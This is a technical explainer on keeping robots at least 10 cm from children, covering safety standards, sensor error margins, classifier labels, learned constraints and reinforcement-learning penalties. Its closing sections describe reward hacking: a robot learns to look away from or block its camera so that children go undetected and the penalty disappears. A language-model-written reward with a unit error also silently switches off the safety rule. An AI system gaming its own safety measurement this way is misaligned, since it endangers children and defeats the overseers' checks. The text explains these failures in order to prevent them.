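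The approach speeds also have an age limit. According to the scope published by Austrian Standards, the national standards body, ISO 13855:2024 covers the protection of people aged 14 and over. It excludes running, jumping and falling, and warns that other kinds of approach may be faster or slower than its values. The scope of the 2010 edition, in ANSI's *ISO 13855:2010* (2010), excluded the same three movements, all of which are common in a nursery. The 1.6 m/s in the example is therefore an adult walking speed applied to children. A toddler may well walk more slowly, but a five-year-old chasing a ball can move faster, and a robot cannot predict which of them will come round the corner.

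For robots that work too close to people to stop in time, standards also allow contact but limit how hard the robot may press or strike. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil. Control Design reports that the limits are based on data about pain thresholds. In the new standard, the limits are in Annex M, which is non-binding guidance, and the same restriction to working adults applies to them.

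Scaling the adult limits down for children would be guesswork. The robot is likely to hit a different part of a child's body, and the force that part can bear is different too. For example, a gripper moving at the height of an adult's hip is level with a small child's face. Someone would therefore have to establish limits for children separately.

Children sometimes approach moving robots, as a boy did at a show in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News, describes a humanoid robot kicking him in the abdomen during a martial-arts performance. He was not seriously hurt. NDTV's *Humanoid robot in clown wig roundhouse kicks child in China*, citing the newspaper Shanghai Daily, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1.

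Accounts differ on whether the boy or the robot moved closer. Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that a kindergarten boy leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. Guessing Headlights' *This Clown-Wigged Martial Arts Robot Was Supposed to Entertain*, a less reliable source, says the robot moved forward, closer to the boy. Under the approach reading of the child-distance rule, that difference could decide whether the robot broke it. Lim writes that such shows feature programmed moves, and it remains unclear whether somebody was also controlling this robot remotely, so the incident is no evidence about trained policies. It shows a child entering the range of a moving leg, the situation the separation formula is meant for.

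### Where people stop an approaching robot

Avoiding a collision is one reason to keep a distance, and people's comfort is another. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2027 conference paper, available in 2026) measured where people want an approaching robot to stop. One at a time, 41 adults aged 18 to 44 sat on a chair while a humanoid robot moved straight towards them from 3.5 m away at 0.4 m/s. The robot was 1.18 m tall, about the height of a six-year-old. Participants pressed a mouse button when it reached the closest distance they still found comfortable. Each of them did this eight times, with four arm postures in two rooms of different widths.

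With the arms down, the robot stopped at an average distance of 62 cm in the narrow room and 66 cm in the wide one. With the arms stretched forward, the average was 98 cm in both. Because people differed widely, Gao and colleagues also calculated the distance that would have been enough in 80% of the trials, which ranged from 88 cm with the arms down to 147 cm with the arms stretched out.

These distances are measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. A seated adult's knees reach well forward of the chair's centre, so the gap between the robot and the person was much smaller than 62 cm, and the figures aren't directly comparable with a 10 cm gap between surfaces. They also include the effects of the delay after the button press and the robot's braking.

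Stretching the robot's arms out moved its foremost point 45 cm forward, but people stopped it only 31 to 36 cm further away. On average, its hands ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its chest had been with the arms down. People may judge the distance partly from the torso, or from the robot's posture as a whole, and Gao and colleagues say they can't tell which from their experiment. A planner that added the length of the arm to a comfortable distance would keep the robot further away than most participants wanted.

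The robot can also change its posture. In a calculation based on these data, a robot with outstretched arms could come no closer than 1.47 m if the estimated chance of being stopped was to stay at or below 20%. If it lowered its arms there, it could continue to 1.10 m under the same limit. No participant saw the robot do this, so how they would react to the arm movement itself is unknown.

Gao and colleagues separate this kind of boundary from physical safety, which they want to keep as an independent hard limit. Adults may keep a robot further away than safety requires, but a curious child in a kindergarten may want to touch it. Training a robot on where children would stop it could therefore teach it to come too close. The size of this effect cannot be estimated from the experiment, because its youngest participant was 18.

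### When the distance is only an estimate

So far we have assumed that the robot can measure the gap exactly, but outside a simulator it has only an estimate. Suppose a policy learns to pass a child at exactly 10 cm, because that is the shortest path the rule allows. If the estimate is too high as often as too low, the robot will actually be closer than 10 cm about half the time.

Training can make the problem of sensing errors worse. A policy trained to take short paths will tend to go where the path looks clear, and some places look clear only because the sensor overestimates the gap there. The errors along the chosen path are then larger than the sensor's average error.

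The usual remedy is to subtract an allowance from the estimated distance. Its size depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 cm, 99.9% of estimates exceed the true distance by no more than 3.09 × 3 = 9.3 cm. The calculation is one-sided because only an overestimate brings the robot too close. This allowance is the term Z_d in the separation formula, and it raises the reaction distance in the example from 0.68 m to about 0.77 m.

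The allowance is nearly as large as the buffer. At 900 measurements a minute, an average of nearly one error a minute would still exceed it. To reduce that to one measurement in a million, engineers would need an allowance of about 14 cm, provided that errors that large still follow the bell curve. Camera errors often don't, because a reflection or a child half hidden by a chair can cause an error of half a metre.

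*Monitoring RAS operation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) applies this method to a camera mounted above a robot arm. A neural network draws a box around the worker and another around the robot, and software converts the corners into positions on the floor plan. The researchers calibrated the camera five times, and the positions varied with a standard deviation of 5 cm. They therefore enlarged the boxes by 5 cm for 68% confidence, 10 cm for 95% and 15 cm for 99.7%.

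Those percentages cover only part of the error. Repeating the calibration shows how much the conversion from image to floor plan varies, but not how accurately the network draws the box. If the network's box cuts off an outstretched hand, all five calibrations will leave out the hand, even though they place the box in slightly different positions. Five repetitions are also too few to establish what happens in three cases out of a thousand. Wang and colleagues warn that the approach is not certified and should not be a robot's only safety system.

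### A child the detector misses

All of these allowances add a margin around a detected position, so they don't help when the detector misses the child. The software then calculates the distance to the nearest person it has found, or treats the area as empty. If that person is 4 m away, subtracting 9 cm still leaves the robot free to move.

A detector can also miss a child whom the network has partly recognised. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and Wang and colleagues suggest discarding detections that score below a threshold such as 80%. This reduces false alarms, but the robot then ignores a child detected with 75% confidence. They acknowledge that the network may miss someone in a single image and expect the continuing stream of images to compensate.

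This helps if the misses are brief and unrelated. In the example, one missed image at 15 images a second delays the reaction by 0.067 s, during which the gap closes by 14 cm, more than the whole buffer. Engineers can allow for that by adding the time between two images to the reaction time. But the causes of misses tend to persist. A child under a table or behind a teacher is just as hard to see in the next image, so a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% may miss the same child for several seconds and then nobody for hours. Hoffmann says in his slides that solutions that work 99.9% of the time are not good enough here.

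Other sensors also have blind spots. Many mobile robots carry a laser scanner that measures distances in a single horizontal plane. Fismen (2025) notes in *A beginner's guide to safe human-robot collaboration*, published in *The Robot Report*, that these scanners usually sit about 20 cm above the floor and do not see an object 10 cm high. Her company sells a competing sensor, but the geometry is easy to check. A scanner at that height can detect a standing toddler's legs but misses the hand of a child lying on the carpet, because the hand is below the plane.

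Children may also be harder for cameras to detect. They are smaller in the image, they crouch and crawl, and furniture that reaches an adult's knees can hide them completely. A detector's overall score may hide the difference between children and adults. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the adults in a set of test images and 95% of the children, and the set contains nine adults for every child. The overall detection rate is 98.6%, but the detector misses children five times as often as adults. Wang and colleagues took their pictures of people from a general collection of photographs and report no separate result for children. Anyone who wants to use such a detector in a kindergarten needs to know how often it misses children of the relevant ages, in the postures and hiding places of that room.

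Engineers can reduce the danger by treating any space the robot cannot see as space that may contain a child. If a child walking at 1.6 m/s disappeared behind a cupboard one second ago, she could now be anywhere within 1.6 m of that spot, as far as walls and furniture allow. The robot then has to slow down near the cupboard until it can see behind it. This doesn't help when the network fails to recognise a child in plain view. For that, the robot needs a second sensor that doesn't have to recognise children, such as one that detects any solid object in its path.

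### Setting the allowance from recorded errors

The allowance of 9 cm relied on a bell curve that real errors may not follow. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the allowance from recorded errors and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Engineers collect situations that they did not use for training and in which they know the true distance, for example from a precise measuring system in the room. For each one they calculate

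error = estimated distance − true distance

and sort the results from smallest to largest. With n recorded errors and an accepted failure rate α, the allowance is the error at position k in the sorted list, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If engineers have 99 errors and accept a failure rate of 5%, k is 95, and they use the 95th smallest error.

This works because the next situation's error is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100 errors, provided that the situation comes from the same mixture as the recorded ones. The error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. When it is no larger, the true distance is at least the estimate minus the allowance.

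High confidence requires a lot of data. For a failure rate of 0.1%, engineers need at least 999 recorded situations. With exactly 999, the allowance equals the largest recorded error. If that error was 14 cm, the robot has to subtract 14 cm, even if a bell curve fitted to the same errors would have given 9 cm.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the situations, including the new one, carries no information. A thousand images from one minute of video don't satisfy this assumption, because they show the same children in nearly the same places and amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tests. Moving the robot to a darker classroom or retraining its policy also breaks the assumption. A retrained policy takes the robot to different places, where its sensors record children from different angles.

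The guarantee also depends on what engineers count as one situation. If they record single measurements, it applies only to a single measurement. They can instead record whole runs and use the largest error in each, just as the robustness of the gap reading depends on the worst moment. The allowance then covers every moment of a new run with the stated probability. This allowance will usually be larger, and 99.9% confidence requires 999 complete runs instead of 999 single measurements.

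Even then, the probability is an average over everyone the robot meets. If 1% of the recorded situations involve crawling children, a 99% guarantee can hold even if the allowance is too small in all of those situations. Engineers can calculate a separate allowance for crawling children, but they need enough recordings of them, and the robot has to recognise that a child is crawling to use it.

The list of errors must also include children the detector missed. If an engineer records errors only when the detector finds someone, the resulting allowance looks safe but ignores the most dangerous cases. Each miss should count as an infinite error, because no finite allowance would have covered it. With 999 situations and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, a single missed child then makes the required allowance infinite, and the robot can't meet the target with that detector at any distance.

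## Teaching the rule through labelled examples

Engineers can also skip the distance estimate and train a model to decide directly from the camera image whether the robot is too close to a child. Such a model, called a classifier, takes in a scene and outputs the probability that it belongs to a class, here "violation". It learns the rule only from examples, so somebody has to produce thousands of scenes and label each one correctly.

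As in the can example, a simulator can generate the scenes and label them automatically. If the gap between the robot and the nearest child is less than 10 cm, the label y is 1, for violation. Otherwise it is 0, so a scene at exactly 10 cm counts as safe. For recordings from a real room, a separate system has to measure the gap.

If engineers place the children at random, most scenes are of little use for learning the 10 cm limit. For example, imagine that a robot with a radius of 25 cm stands in the middle of a room 6 m by 6 m, and one child with a radius of 12 cm is placed at random elsewhere in the room. Of 10,000 such scenes, about 80 break the rule, and fewer than 20 have a gap between 9 and 11 cm, where safe and unsafe scenes are hardest to tell apart. Engineers therefore add scenes close to the limit. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula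 and Ramesh, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm by adding arm positions near the surfaces of obstacles.

### How much worse is a miss?

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. If p is the output probability of a violation, a scene that breaks the rule adds −ln(p) to the loss and a safe scene adds −ln(1 − p), so confident wrong answers cost the most. To make missed violations more expensive, engineers multiply their part by a weight w:

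loss = −[w × y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

With w = 100, an output of 10% for a violation gives a loss of 100 × 2.3 = 230. An output of 90% for a safe scene is equally far from the correct label but gives a loss of only 2.3.

Engineers also have to choose the probability at which the system should warn. Suppose the kindergarten judges a miss to be 100 times worse than a false alarm. If the probability of a violation is p, staying silent has an average cost of 100 × p, and warning has an average cost of 1 × (1 − p). Warning is cheaper when

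100 × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 1%

At that threshold, most warnings in doubtful scenes are false. Of 100 scenes with a 1% probability of being unsafe, about 99 are safe, and a teacher who sees the robot freeze unnecessarily 99 times may switch the warnings off. The ratio of 100 is a judgement about children and teachers that training data cannot supply.

Engineers can easily apply the ratio twice by mistake. Training a classifier with w = 100 raises its outputs above the real probabilities. For a scene with a real probability of 1/101, the output with the lowest expected loss is 50%, so this classifier should warn at 50%. If engineers combine the weight with a threshold of 1%, the robot will warn at a real probability of about 0.01% and may hardly move.

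Adding violations to the training set has a similar effect. If half of the training scenes break the rule but only 1% of the scenes in the classroom do, an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. This correction is only approximate when the added scenes lie unusually close to the limit. Engineers can check the corrected outputs against recordings from the classroom. Among 1,000 scenes with a corrected output of 1%, about ten should be violations.

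### Information that a yes/no label discards

A scene at 9.9 cm gets the opposite label from a nearly identical scene at 10.1 cm, but the same label as a scene at 0 cm, where the robot is touching the child. The loss gives the same penalty for missing the contact as for missing the 9.9 cm violation. If the training set contains hundreds of scenes near the limit and only a few collisions, training can reduce the loss more by classifying the near-limit scenes correctly than by identifying the collisions.

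Labels near the limit are also the least reliable, unless they come from a simulator. Suppose the measuring system has random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A child who is really 10.5 cm away then appears to be closer than 10 cm about 31% of the time:

| True distance | Labels that say "violation" |
|---|---|
| 9.0 cm | 84% |
| 9.9 cm | 54% |
| 10.1 cm | 46% |
| 10.5 cm | 31% |
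| 11.0 cm | 16% |
| 12.0 cm | 2% |

With enough data and no extra weight, a classifier should learn these percentages, so its output for scenes at 10.5 cm will be about 31%. If it warns when its output reaches 1%, warnings begin at about 12.3 cm. The extra 2.3 cm comes from the equipment that produced the labels, and a more precise measuring system would shrink it.

Constant measurement errors are worse than random ones. If the system always measures 1 cm too much, the classifier learns a limit of 9 cm instead of 10 cm, and more data only makes it learn the wrong limit more precisely.

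Engineers can avoid some of these problems by training the model to predict the distance itself, which is called regression. A common loss is

loss = (predicted distance − measured distance)²

Engineers can train a model to predict the distance between the robot and the child instead of a "safe" or "unsafe" label. Repeated measurements of a scene at 10.5 cm might be 9.8, 10.6 and 11.1 cm, and the best prediction is their average. A touch and a gap of 9.9 cm, which would both be labelled "unsafe", have very different distances as targets. If the kindergarten later changes the limit to 15 cm, engineers change one number in the software, whereas a classifier would need new labels and new training.

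Regression has a weakness in ambiguous scenes, though. A patch of colour next to the gripper might be the sleeve of a child 5 cm away, or it might be a cushion, with the nearest child 305 cm away. If both are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 155 cm, which looks safe. A classifier would output a 50% chance of a violation and trigger a warning. When distances are available, training one model to give both outputs seems better.

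### Smoother scores from the same labels

Distances are often unavailable because a person has labelled the images by eye. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that people can easily mark an image as a failure, but find it much harder to give a number for how close the robot is to failing. In their example, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any, and nobody has a formula for how close the bag is to spilling.

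A classifier trained on such labels tends to give nearly the same high score to every safe state, with an abrupt drop at the edge of failure. When software uses the score to compare two possible movements, their scores hardly differ until the robot is close to failure. Nakamura and colleagues changed the training to make the score fall gradually, without adding new labels. They blended the model's internal descriptions of safe and failed images in random proportions and penalised the score if its slope at these blends differed from a chosen value.

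In a simulated driving task, the largest jump in the score from one time step to the next fell by 86%, from an average of 1.2 to 0.17, and the classification remained about as accurate. The researchers then ran the sweets task on a real arm, with 60 attempts for each version. Without correction, the robot spilled in 62% of attempts and succeeded in 38%. When a safety filter corrected its movements using the abrupt score, it never spilled, but it stalled so often that it still succeeded in only 38%. When the filter used the smoother score, the robot also never spilled, and it succeeded in 80%.

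The smoother score changes evenly between internal descriptions of images, so it still doesn't measure physical distance. A score halfway between safe and failed doesn't mean that half the distance to failure remains.

Ravula and Ramesh also replaced a collision classifier with a score that has no upper or lower limit. Training pushed the score to at least +1 for safe arm positions and at most −1 for collisions. With one fixed obstacle, the arm reached its target without colliding in 75.6% of attempts, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions with a classifier. They also changed how the planner used the score, so the new score may not account for the whole difference.

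### Exact labels for simulated children

Labels from a simulation are exact only for the simulated room. When a label records the current distance between the robot and a child, the simulated children mainly need realistic bodies, clothes and postures.

A robot that needs time to stop would benefit more from a label about the near future, such as "the gap will fall below 10 cm within the next second". This label depends on how the simulated children move. If the programmer made them walk around the robot, a scene with a child 60 cm away will usually be labelled "safe", but a real child at that distance may run straight at the robot. The classifier could therefore reproduce every label in the simulation and still misjudge scenes in the kindergarten.

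In Odinokov and Yavorskiy's general method, software also varies the camera's viewpoint, the objects blocking its view, the sensor noise and people's poses. This gives the classifier more varied images, but more poses don't show how a child moves between them.

Recordings of real robots would show realistic children and rooms, but few violations. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) observes that robot datasets mostly show experts completing tasks successfully. It calls whether and how to add synthetic data an open question.

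One compromise is to insert hazards into real images. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) starts from about 90,000 pairs of videos and images of real robot arms and adds hazards, including scenes in which an arm threatens a person or a hand with a knife. The robot and its surroundings stay realistic. These examples are meant to teach models to refuse harmful instructions, so they don't need distances. For the 10 cm rule, someone would have to estimate the gap between the gripper and a hand that exists only in the edited image, so the labels would be less exact than those from simulation.

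None of these works measures how well a distance classifier trained on simulated children performs with real children. The closest evidence on transfer from simulation to reality involves a drone in a room with no moving obstacles. For *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built a realistic simulation of the room from photographs. One of them watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 that looked unsafe, for example because the drone flew too low over a table or through a ladder. The team used these labels to modify the drone's planner, then made 30 real flights, five on each of six routes.

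The real drone avoided some of the behaviour that the person had objected to, but its danger score occasionally rose above the warning threshold, which had not happened in simulation. Feldman and colleagues suspect that differences in flight control and errors in the drone's estimate of its own position caused this. They compared the real flights with simulated flights of the original planner, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer the real drone became. In a kindergarten, moving children would be a further difference from simulation, so the test set should consist of real recordings with measured distances, even if all the training scenes are synthetic.

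### Inferring the rule from people who follow it

Engineers can record people who already behave safely and infer the rule they follow, instead of labelling scenes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they follow. When an expert passes up an attractive option, that suggests a constraint. For example, if the shortest way to the sink passes 5 cm from a sitting child and a teacher with a tray always walks around the child, the shortest way is probably forbidden.

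Suppose the teachers always keep 30 cm away from children when they carry trays. Their behaviour is consistent with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 cm, but an algorithm that assumes they take the shortest permitted route will infer 30 cm. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general problem, because the inferred constraints typically forbid everything the expert did not do. A robot that keeps 30 cm away may be unable to pass between two tables.

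Their remedy is to record many different tasks, because an action the expert avoids in one task may be necessary in another. In the kindergarten, this helps only if some task gives the teachers a reason to go as close as 10 cm. The recordings can also make the inferred limit too small. Teachers touch children when they tie shoelaces and wipe noses, so if the data includes these tasks, the smallest recorded distance is zero and the robot learns no minimum distance. Recording people who steer the robot by remote control would avoid this problem, but the inferred limit would then depend on how cautious the operators were.

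Even ideal demonstrations can't prove that most of the forbidden area is unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) contains a theorem that if a robot moves at most a fixed distance per time step, demonstrations can prove the forbidden area unsafe only to that depth from its edge. For our rule and a robot that moves at most 2 cm per step, that covers only gaps between 8 and 10 cm. Any route that goes closer must first cross this band, so a ban on the band alone would explain why the expert avoided the route. With a distance rule, engineers can fill in the rest because they know that 3 cm is no safer than 9 cm, but they can't do this for a forbidden area of unknown shape.

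The method also requires knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, such as the shortest route, but teachers often have other concerns too. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) notes that suboptimal demonstrations make it hard to guarantee conservative estimates of the safe and unsafe areas, although the estimates tended to be conservative in practice.

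Braking distance can shift the inferred boundary too. If an operator drives a robot arm towards a sitting child at 0.5 m/s, and the arm travels 10 cm before it stops, the operator has to start braking 20 cm from her. The recordings never show the arm moving towards her at that speed from 15 cm away, so the algorithm will treat that situation as forbidden, even though a 15 cm gap satisfies the rule.

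Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, this kind of inference recovers all the states in which failure has become inevitable, rather than only the failures themselves. They tested this with about 200 simulated demonstrations of driving around a circular obstacle, using one agile vehicle and one less able to change speed and direction. The inferred forbidden area for each vehicle resembled the area of inevitable collision they had calculated separately, and it was larger for the less agile vehicle.

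The learned limit includes the braking distance, which is useful for a robot that resembles the one in the demonstrations. But if the kindergarten buys a robot with better brakes, the old limit will keep it further from children than necessary. The written rule of 10 cm would apply to both robots.

### Asking a person to press stop

People can also watch the robot and flag unsafe behaviour. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, proposed that human auditors mark every stretch of a robot's run as acceptable or unacceptable. He presented no experiment and acknowledged that people can't be expected to supervise a robot's training for hours or days.

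Feldman and colleagues ask for much less. A person watches complete runs, usually in simulation, and stops a run at the moment it becomes unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at that moment, which can include its position, orientation and speed, or a compressed camera image. It then gives every new state the score

score = (distance to the nearest stored unsafe state)² − (distance to the nearest safe state)²

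The distances here measure how different two states are, so a low score means the new state resembles one at which the person pressed stop. Conformal prediction sets the warning threshold so that the system misses, on average, no more than a chosen share of the runs the person would have stopped. The method uses the same stored states to compute the score and set the threshold, so it needs no separate set of failures. With 25 stops, the lowest average miss rate it can guarantee is 3.8%.

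The first experiment used a simulated drone whose planner had no information about four obstacles in the room. Collisions provided the labels, so no person had to supply them. Of the original flights, 52% ended in a collision. With a warning system that used 25 stored collisions and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the drone had no collisions in 50 test flights. The system had to raise the alarm often because the planner was so poor.

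Feldman and colleagues also repeated the data collection 20 times and gave the same data to standard classifiers. Only a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did about as well as their method, and only when the safe and unsafe examples had equal total weight in training. Weighting like that in the loss above therefore matters a lot when failures are rare.

In the second experiment, one of the researchers provided the labels by watching 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided drone and stopping 45 in which the drone seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. The team set up the warning system using 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 20 times with new random selections, and the average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate.

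A teacher could label robot behaviour in this way without knowing anything about distances or formulas. Her stops would also cover dangers that the 10 cm rule leaves out, such as a cup of hot tea. But the robot would learn her sense of danger, which may correspond to 5 cm with one child and 40 cm with another. Her stops therefore can't show that the robot keeps 10 cm away. Two teachers may also disagree. Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether the system built from one person's stops recognises the other's. If it doesn't, engineers can keep both systems and issue a warning when either responds.

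People also press the button late. If a teacher takes half a second to react while the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the arm's stored position is 25 cm past the one the teacher reacted to. Engineers can correct for this by storing the state from several time steps earlier.

The guarantee on misses covers only the kinds of failure in the data. In another test, the researchers collected data only from flights that began in one half of the room, then tested the system on flights from both halves. As the share of test flights from the other half grew, the miss rate rose well above the intended 5%. It stayed close to 5% when a quarter of the flights used for data collection had started in that half. The method also assumes that the dangerous states stay the same over time, and Feldman and colleagues leave moving hazards to future work.

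### What happens after a warning

A classifier estimates whether a scene violates the rule. If it outputs a 97% probability of a violation and nothing in the robot uses that number, the arm keeps moving. Either another component has to stop the arm or choose a different movement, or training has to use the output to change the policy.

Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of using the same kind of data, testing them on the drone that had collided in 52% of its flights. When they required the planner to avoid every state that resembled a stored failure, the drone still collided in 32% of 50 simulated flights. With a milder penalty for entering those states, it collided in 30%. The drone steered away from places where it had crashed but hit the corners of the obstacles, where the stored data contained no failures.

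Collisions fell to 14% when the researchers kept using the original planner until its planned path triggered a warning, then steered the drone towards a previously recorded safe flight. Until the warning, the drone therefore stayed in familiar states, where the classifier was more reliable.

Ravula and Ramesh had the same difficulty with their robot arm. Its success rate fell to 33% when the obstacles varied in size and position. They attribute this to their training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and so did not cover the positions the arm reached when their safety score corrected its movements.

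## Penalties and violation budgets in reinforcement learning

A warning can make a robot stop, but the policy stays as it was and will steer towards the same spot next time. To change the policy itself, engineers can let it practise in simulation and charge it for coming too close. The simplest charge is a penalty, which they subtract from the task reward:

total = task reward − weight × depth of intrusion

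The depth of intrusion is how far the robot is inside the buffer. It equals the absolute value of the safety margin when the margin is negative, and zero otherwise.

### What a shortcut is worth

Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for every second a delivery takes. A shortcut past a child saves 3 s, worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points, but brings the robot 5 cm into the buffer for 1 s. If the software measures depth in metres and adds up the penalty over time, the penalty is weight × 0.05 × 1 points. This equals the time saving at a weight of 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, so with any smaller weight, training favours the shortcut. If the shortcut saves 10 s, it is worth 1 point, and the weight must exceed 20 to discourage it.

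The right penalty weight therefore depends on how the furniture is arranged. With a weight of 10, going round the child scores better in the first case and worse in the second, and a teacher can turn the first case into the second by pushing two tables together.

The formula also penalizes brief contact only slightly. At a weight of 6, a robot that bumps into a child for a tenth of a second loses 6 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.06 points, the same as for arriving 0.6 s late. It loses five times as many points for passing 5 cm from her for a full second. Engineers therefore often add a separate penalty for collisions.

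### A robot that stops moving

Setting the penalties far above the value of any shortcut seems an easy way out, but it can produce a robot that never leaves its corner. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) lists typical values for a robot that crosses a crowd: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a mild penalty for coming within 20 cm of a person, and otherwise nothing. A robot that stands still scores 0. If a collision ends the run and we ignore the mild penalty, setting off with a collision probability p is worth

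(1 − p) × 1 − p × 0.25

on average, which is positive as long as p is below 80%. A robot that hits somebody in three out of four attempts would still score better than one that stays put.

With a collision penalty of 10, setting off is worthwhile only if p is below about 9%. An untrained policy collides far more often than that, so early in training nearly every way of moving scores worse than standing still. Training may then settle on standing still before the robot learns to pass people safely. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) also warns that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. Counting collisions doesn't reveal this problem, because a robot that stands still doesn't hit anyone. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* therefore also counts runs in which the robot doesn't reach its goal within 30 s, and attributes most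 of these timeouts to freezing.

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* gives the robot feedback before it collides. The software draws an intimate zone and a wider personal zone around each person and assigns every situation a value, called a potential, that falls as the robot moves into the zones. At each step, the software adds the change in potential to the robot's reward. If the potential were −6 × depth in metres, the robot would lose 0.3 points by moving 5 cm into a zone and regain them by moving back out.

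Over the whole pass, the two amounts cancel except for a small effect of discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. A shortcut that was worth taking before is therefore still worth taking. This kind of signal can help a policy learn sooner what leads to a collision, but the ordinary penalties still have to deter the shortcut.

### Distance penalties around people

Crowd-navigation researchers have used distance penalties for years. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot learned to reach a goal through a simulated crowd, with a reward for arriving and penalties for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people. The distance penalty used the smallest distance during each time step, so it applied even if the robot came too close only between two measurements.

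Reward design has changed little. *KinematicRL* (2026) combines a goal bonus, a collision penalty, a small time penalty and a soft distance penalty. It treats the robot and each person as circles and measures the distance between their centres, so its distance limit is the sum of the two radii and a comfort distance. Robots trained by reinforcement learning can still reach their goals reliably while violating people's personal space (*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, 2026).

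Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, measured how close a humanoid came to obstacles after training with a proximity penalty. In ten simulated runs on a 6 m course with stationary obstacles, the robot spent 1.7 s less than 0.6 m from an obstacle. In other tests of 30 trials each, it never got through a narrow passage, and it got past moving humanoids in 56% of trials. The same penalty weight often led it to fail either by colliding or by becoming so cautious that it made no progress.

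Vu and Liu (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to accompany a simulated person walking among obstacles. The robot spent an average of 2.5 s inside the person's intimate or social zone and succeeded in 86% of 50 trials, compared with 27 s and 62% for an earlier reinforcement-learning method. In some of the failed trials, the robot stopped or took such a long detour that it lost the person.

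The penalty doesn't fully explain this, because a separate controller also kept the robot out of the person's zone. Vu and Liu set the penalty for coming too close to an obstacle at 200 and the reward for staying near the person at 50, and argue that this gives safety strict priority. But the robot can earn the 50 points at every step, so four steps of good tracking offset one step too close to an obstacle. The policy makes 30 decisions a second, so those four steps take about 0.13 s.

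A single penalty total also doesn't show whether a robot intrudes often or deeply. The depth penalty above is the same for a 1 cm intrusion lasting 5 s as for a 5 cm intrusion lasting 1 s. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports frequency and depth separately, as the share of time steps in which the robot enters places where people are about to be and how close it comes to people in those steps.

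### Reward code written by a language model

Engineers can also prompt a language model to write the reward as a short program. An automated loop can then train a robot with several versions of the program and prompt the model to improve them using the results.

Suppose the model writes the penalty as 6 × max(0, 0.10 − distance), which is correct if the distance is in metres. If the simulator supplies centimetres, a child at 9 cm gives 0.10 − 9 = −8.9, so the penalty is zero, and it stays zero until the gap is less than a millimetre. The program runs without an error message, and the robot learns to ignore the rule. Ye and colleagues' answer key contained a similar mistake with a 5 cm limit.

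Even if a language model turns "keep 10 cm from children" into a correct program, the penalty still needs a weight. The right weight depends on how much time shortcuts save in the robot's building, which the rule doesn't specify. If the loop that revises the program keeps whichever version leads to the most deliveries, it will tend to keep a weak penalty, because detours take time. Engineers should therefore also compare the versions on violations, using a check that the language model didn't write.

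They can also test the program before any training. With a weight of 6, placing a simulated child 11, 9 and 0 cm from the robot should give penalties of 0, 0.06 and 0.6 points per second, respectively. This test takes a few minutes and would reveal the error in units, a reversed sign or a distance measured from the robot's base.

### When the robot can avoid the penalty by looking away

If the penalty uses the distance measured by the robot's own camera, the robot can reduce the penalty by moving away from the child or by losing sight of her. With a penalty weight of 10, the shortcut that saves 3 s gains 0.3 points, but the 0.5-point penalty for the intrusion outweighs that gain if the camera detects the child throughout. If the robot turns its head to the wall as it passes, the software detects no child, so the penalty is zero and the robot keeps the 0.3 points.

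Training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher totals, so once the robot happens to try turning its head, training will make it do so more often. The robot doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. It might also learn to hold a tray in front of the lens, or to approach from the side where its detector works worst. If engineers train the detector together with the policy, training can even make the detector less sensitive to children.

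In a simulator, engineers can prevent this by calculating the penalty from the true positions while giving the policy only the camera images. Looking for children then improves the score, because the robot loses points for coming too close whether it sees them or not. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* calculates its potential from the full state of the simulator, which the robot doesn't need after training. To train in a real room, the distances would have to come from fixed cameras or another system that the robot can't influence.

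### A budget instead of a weight

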